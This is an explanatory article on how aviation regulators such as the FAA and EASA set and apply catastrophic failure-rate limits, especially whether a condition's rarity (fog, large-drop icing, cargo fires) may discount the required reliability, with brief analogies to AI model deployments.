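# Certifying failure rates for rare, hazardous operating conditions, and what this means for AI systems

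## What is a failure rate in a rare operating condition?

In safety certification, a regulator, or a body acting for one, decides whether a product is safe enough to use. For airliners, reactors and many other machines, the decision depends partly on a limit on how often a dangerous failure may happen. This limit is awkward to apply when a failure is dangerous only in rare circumstances.

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Suppose one model has a fault that occasionally makes it show a false height just before touchdown. On a clear day, the pilots can see the runway, so they disregard the reading and land by eye. In thick fog, the automatic landing system follows the false height, the pilots can't see the runway to check it, and the aircraft hits the ground hard enough to kill people on board.

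If thick fog is present at one landing in 10,000, the fault can kill only at those landings. The certifier has to decide whether the manufacturer may multiply the chance of the fault by the chance of fog and compare the much smaller product with the ceiling. The alternative is to require an altimeter that is good enough for a landing in fog, however rare such landings are.

The case is simplified, but its parts all appear in the rulebooks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts landings in poor visibility by decision height, the height at which the pilots must either see the runway or abandon the landing. In EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), Category III covers landings with a decision height below 30 metres or with none at all. For a less demanding kind of approach, with decision heights between 45 and 60 metres, EASA's *CS AWO.B.SACATI.119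 General* (2022) and the clauses after it require that false height readings leading to a hazardous situation be "extremely remote". EASA also forbids manufacturers from reducing an autopilot's failure probabilities because crews use it for only some of their landings, since an automatic landing must be no less safe than a manual one. This rule is related to the certifier's question, but it concerns how often crews use a piece of equipment, not how rare a kind of weather is.

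### The terms

A hazard is a state of affairs that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft descending on a false height. Severity is how bad the harm would be, whatever its likelihood. For Category III landings, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) refers manufacturers to Europe's general rule on aircraft systems, CS 25.1309, for judging the effects of guidance failures. The American rule has the same number, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to comply with it in an advisory circular. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five grades of severity. A failure with no safety effect needs no limit. The other four have limits, which the FAA treats as orders of magnitude:

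| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

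The FAA calls the limit on hazardous failures "extremely remote" and has harmonised its terms with EASA's. The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde.

The severity of a failure depends on the conditions in which it happens as well as on which part fails. When the FAA asks a manufacturer to grade a failure, the manufacturer must consider the phase of flight, bad weather and events outside the aircraft. The same false height reading might therefore be graded minor on a clear day and catastrophic in fog.

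An operating condition is a describable state of the environment, the task or the system in which a product runs, such as icing, landing in fog or, for software, access to a hospital network. Designers of driverless cars and trains specify the conditions a system must handle and call this set its operational design domain. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, assigns a probability to each condition in the domain so that testers can sample conditions in the proportions in which they occur. The system should not run in conditions outside its domain. Fog is a harder case because the manufacturer wants to sell an aircraft that can land in it.

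Exposure is the share of a system's operation that falls in a given condition. The conditional failure rate is how often the system fails dangerously, counting only operation in that condition, and the overall failure rate is how often it fails dangerously, counting all operation. Discounting for exposure means accepting a higher conditional failure rate because the condition is rare.

Aviation engineers also use the phrase "exposure time", which means something else. The FAA defines it as the time between when an item was last known to work and when it will next be known to work. It matters for latent failures, which are faults that nobody detects when they occur. Suppose the altimeter develops its fault once in a million flight hours, and the fault goes unnoticed in clear weather but would be revealed by a test every ten hours. The exposure time is then ten hours, and the chance that the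 fault is present just before a test is about 1 in 100,000. More frequent testing would shorten the exposure time but would not change the exposure to fog, which is still 1 in 10,000.

### How the two rates fit together

Divide all operation into conditions that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the exposures, which add up to 1, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the conditional failure rates. Then

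overall rate = e₁ × r₁ + e₂ × r₂ + … + eₙ × rₙ

This is true by definition. If a failure is dangerous in only one condition, the terms for all other conditions are zero, and the overall rate is the exposure to that condition times the conditional rate.

In an example from Wiesbrock, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its conditional failure rates are 5% for cats and 15% for dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an overall failure rate of 6%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 14%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at roughly three to four, the rate would be about 9.3%. All three figures are correct for the same classifier. An overall failure rate describes a system under a particular mix of conditions, so it can change even when the system stays the same. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear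 Regulation (ONR), also notes that the rate of failure depends on the environment as well as on the system.

The failure rate in the identity must be the rate in fog, not the average across all weather. Suppose the altimeter fault is recorded on one landing in 100,000 across all weather. Multiplying that by the 1 in 10,000 for fog gives one in a billion, which is right only if the fault is no more common in fog than elsewhere. If damp air makes the fault 20 times as likely as on the average landing, the conditional rate is 1 in 5,000 and the overall rate is 20 in a billion. The FAA tells manufacturers who combine a condition's probability with a system's failure probability to make sure that the two are independent, or to account for whatever links them.

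### One in a billion, with and without the discount

This example assumes a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion operations and a dangerous condition that is present in 1 operation in 10,000. That frequency is realistic, since the FAA accepts a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 flights for rejected take-offs, in which the crew abandons the take-off run.

With full discounting, the manufacturer has to keep the exposure multiplied by the conditional rate at or below one in a billion. With an exposure of 1 in 10,000, the conditional rate can be as high as 1 in 100,000. Without discounting, the conditional rate itself has to stay at or below one in a billion.

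A fleet that makes a billion landings makes 100,000 of them in fog. Under full discounting, the certifier accepts one expected crash among those 100,000. Without discounting, the certifier would accept only one expected crash in a billion fog landings, which the fleet would take ten trillion landings to reach.

The gap between the two rules widens as the condition gets rarer:

| Exposure | Conditional rate allowed with full discounting | Conditional rate allowed without discounting |
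|---|---|---|
| Always present | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | Certain failure | 1 in a billion |

Under full discounting, a system that fails every time the condition occurs would still pass if the condition occurred only once in a billion operations, as the bottom row shows. A certifier could instead limit the discount, for instance by giving credit for rarity only down to 1 in 100. In the fog case, that would allow a conditional rate of 1 in 10 million.

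Several rare conditions can also share the same limit on the overall failure rate. If ten separate conditions, each present in 1 operation in 10,000, can cause the same catastrophe, and the manufacturer lets the conditional rate rise to 1 in 100,000 in each, the ten terms in the identity add up to an overall rate of ten in a billion. How far the manufacturer can relax the conditional rate for one condition therefore depends on how much the others contribute to the overall rate.

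### Per hour, per flight, per deployment

Each of these rates is a number of failures per unit, such as a flight or a flight hour, and the choice of unit can make a risk look large or small. For example, the FAA accepts a probability of 2 in 1,000 per flight, or 3 in 10,000 per flight hour, that an airliner exceeds its maximum operating speed. The first number is nearly seven times the second, although both describe the same aircraft.

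Measuring failures per flight hour can make a system look safer just because its flights are longer. Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically once in 100 million landings, and each flight has one landing. On ten-hour flights, its rate is one in a billion per flight hour, which meets the ceiling. On one-hour flights, the same system exceeds the ceiling by a factor of ten. The nine extra hours lower the rate without improving safety, since the failure can't happen during them. To prevent this for failures specific to one phase of flight, the FAA has the manufacturer calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight.

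Some limits apply per demand, meaning each occasion on which a protective system has to act. An excess-deviation alert warns the crew that the aircraft has strayed too far from its approach path. For approaches with decision heights of 45 to 60 metres, EASA lets the alert fail to operate when required no more than once in 1,000 approaches. This limit is much looser than one in a billion, but it is a conditional rate, so it doesn't include how rarely the alert is needed. If aircraft strayed that far on one approach in 10,000 (an invented figure), the crew would go without a needed alert on at most one approach in 10 million.

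For software that serves many users, failure rates can also be given per session or per deployment per year, where a deployment is one installation of an AI model with its own tools, permissions, users and surroundings. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session in a million, and a deployment runs 10,000 sessions a day. That is 3.65 million sessions a year, with three or four dangerous failures on average. The risk looks negligible per session, even though the deployment is close to certain to have at least one failure in a year.

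Exposure also depends on the unit. Suppose one deployment in 10,000 has access to a hospital network and runs a hundred times as many sessions as a typical one. Exposure is then 1 in 10,000 by deployment and about 1 in 100 by session. If the ceiling is one in a billion *per session*, the identity must use the session figure, and full discounting allows a conditional rate of 1 in 10 million. Using the deployment figure by mistake would give 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times too lenient.

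### Average, obligation and evidence

Arguments about discounting tend to run three questions together.

If one landing in 10,000 is in fog, and one in 100,000 of those foggy landings ends in a crash, the identity gives an average of one fog crash per billion landings across the fleet. A fault that causes a crash once in a billion landings, whatever the weather, would produce the same average. Someone who objects to discounting the failure rate in fog because fog is rare can still accept this.

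The failure rate in a condition bears on what manufacturers and regulators owe to the people who are in it. Passengers on a foggy approach face a risk of 1 in 100,000, and clear skies over other airports do not lower it. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system for driverless trains is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system passes even though it misses people with dark skin at twice the allowed rate. Wiesbrock argues that the limit has to apply to each group separately, and cites the German constitution's ban on unequal treatment.

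It is debatable how far this applies to fog. The same people bear the extra risk from the train every day, whereas fog can affect almost anyone who flies. A hospital whose network an AI model can reach seems more like the people on the track, because it is in the dangerous condition all year.

A manufacturer entitled to the discount still has to establish both numbers behind it, the exposure and the conditional failure rate. For the exposure, the FAA wants statistically valid data or service experience to support the probability a manufacturer proposes for a condition. The conditional rate is harder to establish, because a million ordinary landings include only about 100 in fog. An altimeter that causes a fatal crash once in 1,000 foggy landings would probably get through all 100 safely, so 100 safe landings can't distinguish it from one that causes a fatal crash once in 100,000. A manufacturer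 who forgoes the discount doesn't have to measure how often fog occurs, but does have to support a conditional rate of one in a billion, starting from the same 100 landings.

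## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion limit come from?

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from aircraft accident rates while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA gives the derivation in an appendix to its guidance. In the 1960s, the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

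Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), whose role EASA later took over, wrote in their own *System Design and Analysis* that it was reasonable that systems on new aircraft should cause serious accidents no more often than systems on existing aircraft did. The limit therefore came from the safety record at the time, not from a calculation of how many deaths the public would accept.

A limit on the total is hard to enforce, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system on board and added up the results. The British authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical. When it carried the Concorde rules over into its general airworthiness requirements, it assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all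 hydraulic pressure, whatever combination of broken parts brings it about. The whole derivation fits on one line:

1 in a million × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the JAA admitted that it had assumed the last, 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three severe accidents per 10 million hours, three times the total that the British authority had in mind. With 20 conditions, they would cause one per 50 million hours.

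One in a billion is therefore the limit for each catastrophic failure condition, not for the aircraft as a whole. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents.

The FAA has kept its figures since the 1970s because aircraft certified under them have proved acceptably safe in service. It doesn't present them as goals or forecasts for the accident rate. The service record is better evidence than the original arithmetic, but it is evidence for the whole certification method, and the number is only one part of that. It can't show how safe aircraft would have been if manufacturers had met the number and ignored the rest.

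The American regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" but doesn't give a number. The FAA gives the one-in-a-billion figure in guidance, which manufacturers may follow or replace with another method the agency accepts. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that most recently revised these requirements, the agency established its safety criteria for aircraft systems in 1970. It didn't attach numbers to them until 1982.

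### Matching probability to severity

The FAA uses four probability terms to set its limits on minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. It defines each term both by how often an airline or manufacturer would expect to see a failure over the years and by a range of probabilities per flight hour.

| Term | Expected occurrences | Probability per flight hour | Most severe failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
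| Probable | At least once in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Minor |
| Remote | Not in the life of each aircraft, but perhaps several times across a number of them | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Major |
| Extremely remote | Perhaps a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | Hazardous |
| Extremely improbable | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion or less | Catastrophic |

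Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100. These limits are approximate because data on component failure rates are seldom precise. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the stated limit, so a catastrophic failure condition with a probability of 3 in a billion can pass. For major failures, the usual tolerance is a factor of two.

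In 1982 the FAA used a scale with fewer steps, sorting aircraft functions into non-essential, essential and critical. The essential category covered what the British had divided into major and hazardous. The FAA added a separate hazardous category to its regulation only in 2024.

Severity also determines how much analysis a manufacturer has to do. The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, listing what each system does and what would happen if the system stopped doing it or did it wrongly. For a minor failure, the manufacturer usually needs no calculation and only has to show that the design and installation keep the failure from affecting other functions. For a major one, a good service record on similar equipment is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic failures normally need a detailed analysis, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to every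 combination of failures that could cause it. Even then, the FAA can accept engineering judgement without a calculation if the system is simple and closely resembles one with a good record.

### What the number does not cover

The FAA treats a calculated probability below one in a billion as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. If experience indicates that the failure can happen, the design isn't acceptable despite the calculation. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a certain failure at one in 10 billion per flight hour, but the same failure occurs on a similar aircraft after 5 million hours. The analyst most likely left something out.

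The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, be catastrophic. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, and the aircraft must survive that failure. This principle is older than the numerical limit, and it explains why the Concorde standard gave no figure for an individual catastrophic failure condition. When the British authority later introduced the one-in-a-billion figure, it did not apply it to single failures.

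The rule can accept one design and reject another with the same calculated risk. Suppose the first design has two parts that do the same job, each part fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated. On a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is one in 10 billion. The second design has a single part that supposedly fails once in 10 billion hours. Normally, only the first design is acceptable.

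One reason for treating them differently is the quality of the evidence. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours from parts in service, but no one has 10 billion hours of experience with a single part. The JAA wrote that experience of a failure never having happened "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". The weak point of the two-part design is its assumption that the failures are unrelated. If both parts sit in the same bay and a leak can flood it, the chance of losing both is the chance of the leak. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

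There are exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but may not use a probability to argue this. The FAA also makes some allowance for single failures that would be catastrophic only in rare outside conditions. Other regulations cover some failures that designers can't rule out this way, including engine parts that burst through their casing and debris from a broken propeller.

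### Mistakes in design and software

The one-in-a-billion limit suits parts that wear out or break, such as pumps, valves and circuits. Engineers can count how many pumps fail in a million hours and expect the next million to be similar. But a design mistake, such as a wrong instruction in a flight computer's program, is present in every aircraft with that program from its first flight, and it causes trouble whenever the circumstances that trigger it occur.

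The JAA did not apply its numerical method directly to software because it considered it infeasible to estimate the number and kinds of errors that remain after development and testing. The FAA similarly notes that, while it may be possible to test a simple system exhaustively, a complex system may have states that engineers cannot identify, or too many states to test.

The FAA's alternative is development assurance, a planned and systematic effort to find and correct mistakes in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, including how it must stay safe when it interacts with other systems. It then checks that these requirements are complete and correct, that the finished design meets them, and that a fault in one place can't spread. For software, the FAA recognises DO-178, a standard from the American aviation standards body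 RTCA. The more severe the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work has to be.

As a result, regulators certify airliners without requiring proof that their software fails less than once in a billion hours. A manufacturer may calculate that the computers running the software will rarely break down, but the case for the software itself depends on how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it. Careful work makes mistakes less likely but doesn't show how many remain. The regulators accepted this gap in the evidence rather than ask for a failure rate that they thought nobody could support.

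Software also makes independence harder to achieve. If two computers run the same program, one mistake in it can disable both at the same moment, even if they have separate power supplies. The FAA tells manufacturers to look for errors that could make several parts of a system fail together.

In several other cases the FAA doesn't ask for a rate because nobody could calculate a meaningful one. It considers the probability of pilot error impossible to quantify at present. The manufacturer may assume that the crew will deal with a problem if they can recognise it and handle it without excessive work; otherwise the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The analysis of external events excludes sabotage. Emergency lighting and some escape equipment are exempt from the probability limits because evacuations happen in too many different ways to estimate how likely each one is. The FAA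 instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for this equipment.

### Calculating the average per flight hour

For failures that do have a meaningful rate, the FAA limits the "average probability per flight hour". This is the number of times the failure condition should occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they should fly. The FAA breaks the calculation into four steps:

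1. Estimate the length of an average flight and of each phase within it, such as take-off, climb and cruise.
2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight.
3. Average that probability over many flights.
4. Divide by the length of the average flight in hours.

For a single part that is working when the flight begins, the second step is short. Write λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the part's failure rate in each phase, and T₁, T₂ and so on for the length of each phase in hours. Then

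probability of failure on the flight = 1 − exp[−(λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λₙTₙ)]

When the probability is very small, this is almost exactly λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + … + λₙTₙ, the sum of each phase's failure rate multiplied by its length. The third step is needed because a latent failure can persist for many flights, which makes later flights riskier than the first flight after a check.

Suppose losing both of an aircraft's flight-control computers would be catastrophic. Each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, the failures are unrelated, and the crew confirm before every flight that both are working. On a five-hour flight, each computer has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 1 in 400 million. Dividing by five gives one in 2 billion per flight hour, which is within the limit. On a ten-hour flight, the same calculation gives one in a billion, which only just meets it. The risk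 *per hour* doubles because a longer flight leaves more time for the second computer to fail after the first.

Using an average flight can therefore understate the risk. If half of an airline's flights last two hours and half last eight, the average is five hours, but the figure for the two computers is about 36% higher than if every flight lasted five hours. The long flights add more risk than the short ones remove. When the difference is significant, the FAA wants a more realistic model than an average flight. To approve long routes far from a suitable airport, it has the manufacturer assume the longest flight with the longest diversion.

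The failure rates in the calculation are averages too. They apply to parts that are past early manufacturing defects and not yet wearing out, and the manufacturer has to schedule replacements where wear would otherwise raise the rate. They should include failures from all causes, including the part's operating environment.

### Failures that matter in one phase of flight

For a failure that matters in only one phase, such as the landing fault described earlier, the FAA has the manufacturer divide the probability per flight by one hour, not by the length of the flight. An example from *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned article on the MathPages website, helps compare this rule with the alternatives. In it, a system causes catastrophic failures at a rate of 20 in a billion per hour during the first 30 minutes of each flight and none afterwards. The probability per flight is 20 in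 a billion per hour multiplied by half an hour, or 10 in a billion, however long the flight lasts.

If the manufacturer averages over the whole flight, the result is one in a billion per hour for a ten-hour flight, which passes, and five in a billion per hour for a two-hour flight, which fails.

Averaging over the flight discounts the failure rate by the share of the flight spent in the dangerous condition. The dangerous half-hour is 5% of a ten-hour flight, so a conditional failure rate of 20 in a billion averages out to one in a billion. On a two-hour flight, the half-hour is 25% of the flight and the average is five in a billion.

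The FAA's rule gives 10 in a billion for each aircraft, which is ten times the limit. To comply, the manufacturer would have to cut the failure rate during the first half-hour from 20 in a billion to two in a billion, unless the FAA allows some tolerance.

An earlier JAA rule was worded differently. For a function that the crew use only during one operation, such as take-off or landing, it based the acceptable probability on the actual duration of that operation. On the most natural reading, the manufacturer would divide 10 in a billion by half an hour and get back the original 20 in a billion per hour.

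| Method | Ten-hour flight | Two-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole flight | 1 in a billion | 5 in a billion |
| Divide the probability per flight by one hour (FAA, 2024) | 10 in a billion | 10 in a billion |
| Divide by the actual length of the phase (JAA) | 20 in a billion | 20 in a billion |

Only the JAA method compares the full conditional failure rate with the limit. The FAA method still halves the manufacturer's rate in this example, because the dangerous phase lasts half an hour and the FAA divides by a full hour. For a six-minute phase, it would reduce the rate by nine-tenths.

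MathPages favours averaging over the whole flight, which it traces to an earlier draft of the FAA guidance. It argues from the derivation of the limit. If 100 failure conditions together may cause one accident per 10 million flight hours, each may have at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident in those hours. Aircraft on ten-hour flights make a million take-offs in 10 million hours, so a probability of 10 in a billion per take-off gives a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, which is the share allowed. At the same probability per take-off, aircraft on two-hour flights have five times the risk because they make five times as many take-offs. Averaging therefore reproduces the accident rate that the British authority set out to limit. By that standard, the FAA's phase rule is ten times stricter than necessary for the long-haul aircraft.

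The argument is sound if the aim is to limit accidents per hour flown. MathPages defends that aim by starting from deaths per passenger-mile, the usual measure of transport risk, and noting that large jets cruise at similar speeds, so hours can stand in for miles. But a passenger faces the danger of take-off once per flight, however long the flight is. Average flight length is also partly a forecast. If airlines later put a long-haul aircraft on shorter routes, its average risk per hour rises, while the figure under the FAA's phase rule stays the same.

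The FAA's rule produces an odd result when the phase is long. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion per hour and is catastrophic at any point in a ten-hour flight. The average probability is one in a billion per hour, so the system meets the limit. Now suppose the failure is catastrophic only during an eight-hour cruise. The probability of catastrophe per flight falls to eight in a billion, but the rule divides this by one hour, giving eight in a billion per hour. The system now exceeds the limit even though it is safer. The rule makes more sense for short phases such as take-off and landing, but the FAA sets no maximum length.

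Every flight includes a take-off, so a manufacturer can't argue that take-offs are rare. But most flights don't land in thick fog, and the phase rule doesn't settle whether the manufacturer may first multiply the probability per flight by the chance of fog.

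## When may an aircraft maker count a condition's rarity?

In American certification, a manufacturer usually can't multiply a failure's probability by the chance of fog. In paragraph 7.8 of its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to use a probability of 1 for a condition they designed the aircraft to handle, such as Category III landings. If the altimeter fault would be catastrophic in thick fog, the manufacturer has to meet the failure-rate limit as though every landing were in thick fog.

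A manufacturer may, however, count certain kinds of ice, gusts and fires at their actual frequency, within limits that depend on how many parts have to fail before people die.

### Choosing a probability

The probability of a condition matters only when something has failed. Otherwise, the FAA expects the equipment an aircraft needs for safe flight to work throughout the aircraft's operating range and in any weather the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, including turbulence, lightning and rain. A manufacturer can't excuse a computer that stops in heavy rain by showing that heavy rain is rare.

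For failures, the FAA usually starts by treating the condition as certain, with a probability of 1. It does this for Category III landings, for flight in cloud, where pilots rely on their instruments, and for landings on runways as short as the flight manual allows. But an appendix lists conditions with accepted probabilities that a manufacturer may use without further justification. The last column of this table divides the limit of one in a billion by the accepted probability. The result would be the highest allowable probability of the system being out of action when the condition arises, if multiplication were the only test.

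| Condition | Accepted probability | Chance of system failure that multiplication alone would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary icing | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| Supercooled large-drop icing | 1 in 100 per flight hour | 1 in 10 million |
| Gust or turbulence at the design limit | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fire in a cargo compartment | 4 in 100 million per flight, or 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour | About 1 in 35 |

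The list isn't exhaustive, and a manufacturer may propose other conditions or figures if it has data to support them. The FAA wants to agree on these early in the project. For a few conditions, such as air colder than −70 °C or icing worse than the aircraft's certification covers, the appendix has no accepted figure, and the manufacturer must use a probability of 1 unless it can justify a lower one.

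The appendix also gives no accepted probability of meeting ice of a specific droplet size and temperature on a given flight. This gap matters because a manufacturer can make almost any condition look rare by describing it narrowly enough. Ordinary icing is assigned a probability of 1, but icing with one particular droplet size and temperature might occur on one flight in 10,000. If manufacturers could use such figures freely, they could divide ordinary icing into hundreds of rare conditions and count the rarity of each in their favor.

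Rarity also plays a small part in assessing how severe a failure is. Manufacturers have to consider weather that would make a failure worse, but the FAA asks them to combine several aggravating factors only if they expect those factors to occur together.

### One failure in two kinds of icing

Supercooled water stays liquid below its normal freezing point and turns to ice when an aircraft hits it. Small drops tend to freeze near the front edge of the wing, while large ones can run further back before freezing. Suppose an ice-protection system fails once in 10 million flight hours, and the failure is catastrophic in icing but harmless in clear air. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every flight lasts one hour and the crew check the system before each one.

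If the failure is dangerous in ordinary icing, the manufacturer multiplies one in 10 million by 1, and the result is 100 times the limit of one in a billion. If the failure is dangerous only in large-drop icing, perhaps because the system protects an area that small drops never reach, the manufacturer multiplies by 1 in 100 and gets one in a billion, which meets the limit.

Aircraft spend much of their time outside ice, but the maker must set the probability of ordinary icing to 1, ignoring how often it occurs. The maker can count the full rarity of large-drop icing, at least at this stage of the assessment.

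The calculation changes if the failure is latent, because a hidden fault can remain until the aircraft encounters icing. Suppose the crew can't check the system and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours. The average chance that the fault is present is then 1 in 20,000. Multiplying this by the same 1 in 100 for large-drop icing gives 1 in 2 million per flight hour, which is 500 times the limit.

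When the FAA proposed tighter rules on latent failures in 2022, it cited an accident in which a hidden fault combined with a second fault rather than with bad weather. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve controlling a thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. A short circuit then occurred, and the two faults together deployed the reverser in flight. The crash killed 223 people.

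### Independence

As with the altimeter in damp air, the FAA lets a manufacturer multiply the two probabilities only if the failure and the condition are independent or the manufacturer accounts for the link between them. In the icing example, one in 10 million therefore has to be the failure rate in large-drop icing. Suppose it is instead the average over all flying, and the system fails only when large drops overload it. All the failures then happen in 1% of flying, so the failure rate in large-drop icing is one in 100,000. Multiplying that by 1 in 100 gives one in 10 million again, so the manufacturer gets no credit for the condition's rarity.

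The FAA describes several kinds of study that look for such links. A zonal safety analysis examines equipment installed close together, where a problem in one system can spread to its neighbours. A particular risk analysis follows an outside event, such as a fire, a bird strike or lightning, through every system it could affect. A common mode analysis looks for shared weaknesses, including design or maintenance mistakes and environmental effects. In its 2024 rule, the FAA explains that a safety assessment generally assumes that an event like a bird strike happens, without giving it a probability, so the manufacturer has to find out what the bird would damage even if such strikes are rare.

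A failure can also cause the condition that makes it dangerous. For example, a faulty airspeed display might lead pilots to fly so slowly that they need a stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift. If the same fault silences that warning, the maker cannot count the usual rarity of slow flight, because the fault itself can cause slow flight.

### When a single failure is enough

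If the failure in the large-drop example comes from a single part, the FAA will generally reject the design even though the product of the two probabilities meets one in a billion. Its rule against catastrophic single failures applies even when the failure is catastrophic only in a particular kind of weather.

Counting the rarity of large-drop icing therefore lowers the reliability that each part needs, but the aircraft still needs a backup. For example, a wing might have two heaters that fail independently, either of which can keep it clear. On a one-hour flight in ordinary icing, the chance of both failing must be less than one in a billion, so each heater could fail about once in 32,000 hours. In large-drop icing, each could fail ten times as often, or about once in 3,200 hours.

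The FAA makes exceptions:

- The condition is itself "extremely remote", which means on the order of one in 10 million per flight hour or rarer.
- The condition lies outside the normal flight envelope, the range of flight that the FAA defines as normal in separate guidance on flight controls.
- The manufacturer justifies some other case, and the certifying authority accepts it individually.
- In limited cases, a system without a backup protects against the condition, and the system meets a separate reliability requirement.

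Few of the conditions in the appendix are rare enough for the first exception. Large-drop icing, at 1 in 100 per flight hour, is about 100,000 times too common, and a gust at the design limit is about 100 times too common. Cargo fires, at 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour, are rare enough.

The second exception is also narrower than it might look, because an uncommon event can still count as normal. Crews abandon a landing and climb away on only about seven flights in 10,000, but the FAA says manufacturers should treat this manoeuvre as part of the normal operating envelope.

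### Cargo fires

A cargo fire-protection system detects and suppresses fires. Losing the system has no effect on a flight without a fire, but an unsuppressed fire could destroy the aircraft. According to the appendix, cargo fires occur on one in 25 million flights.

If the manufacturer only had to multiply the rate of fires by the chance that the protection is out of action, a very poor system would pass. Fires start 3.5 times in every 100 million flight hours, so the protection could be out of action 1 time in 35 and uncontrolled fires would still occur only once in a billion hours. About 29 of every 1,000 flights could be unprotected.

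The FAA prevents this by setting a minimum reliability for the protection. Any single failure that removes the protection must meet the criteria for a major failure, so it can happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If the crew would find such a failure before the next one-hour flight, the chance of a fire coinciding with it is about one in 3 trillion per flight hour. That is nearly 3,000 times below the catastrophic limit, so in this case the minimum determines how reliable the protection must be, rather than the catastrophic limit.

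The difference is smaller when a failure can stay hidden. With a test every 1,000 hours, multiplication would allow about one failure in 17,500 hours, and the floor is about six times stricter. The manufacturer also has to eliminate hidden failures of this kind where practical, and otherwise limit how long they stay hidden. The FAA accepts, as one method, keeping the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1 in 1,000. A system that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

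Even with the floor, the manufacturer gets credit for the rarity of fires. Without that credit, losing the protection would itself count as catastrophic, and the manufacturer would need a backup and a failure rate of one in a billion. Instead, it can build a system without a backup that fails up to 10,000 times as often. Showing that fires are even rarer wouldn't lower the standard any further.

### How good are the exposure figures?

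The appendix gives two figures for how often an aircraft gets into a situation that requires a stall warning. The first, based on "in-service observation", is 1 in 100 flights. The second, from an FAA-sponsored study at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is 4 in a million flights. The first is 2,500 times the second, and the appendix doesn't specify which to use.

Suppose that losing the warning when the crew needs it would be catastrophic, and that the limit is one in a billion per flight. The system may then be out of action on at most one flight in 10 million using the first figure, or one in 4,000 using the second. If it were out of action on one flight in 100,000, the risk would be 100 times the limit using the first figure and one twenty-fifth of the limit using the second.

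Whether a design needs a backup could also depend on which figure is used. For actual stalls, the older figure is 1 in 100,000 flights, while the Dutch study gives 3 in 100 million flight hours. Only the second is low enough for the exception for extremely remote conditions.

For six conditions, the appendix gives both an older figure and a newer, lower one from the Dutch studies. The difference is only a factor of two or three for strong winds at take-off and landing. The older figures were probably cautious round numbers, in which case manufacturers who relied on them overstated the risk. That is reassuring about aircraft already in service, but a manufacturer who switches to the newer figures gives up most of this margin.

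The appendix's entry for how often crews need to dump fuel looks like a mistake. It lists 1.5 times in 10,000 flights but 2.5 times in 10,000 flight hours, which would make the average flight 36 minutes long. The two numbers may be swapped.

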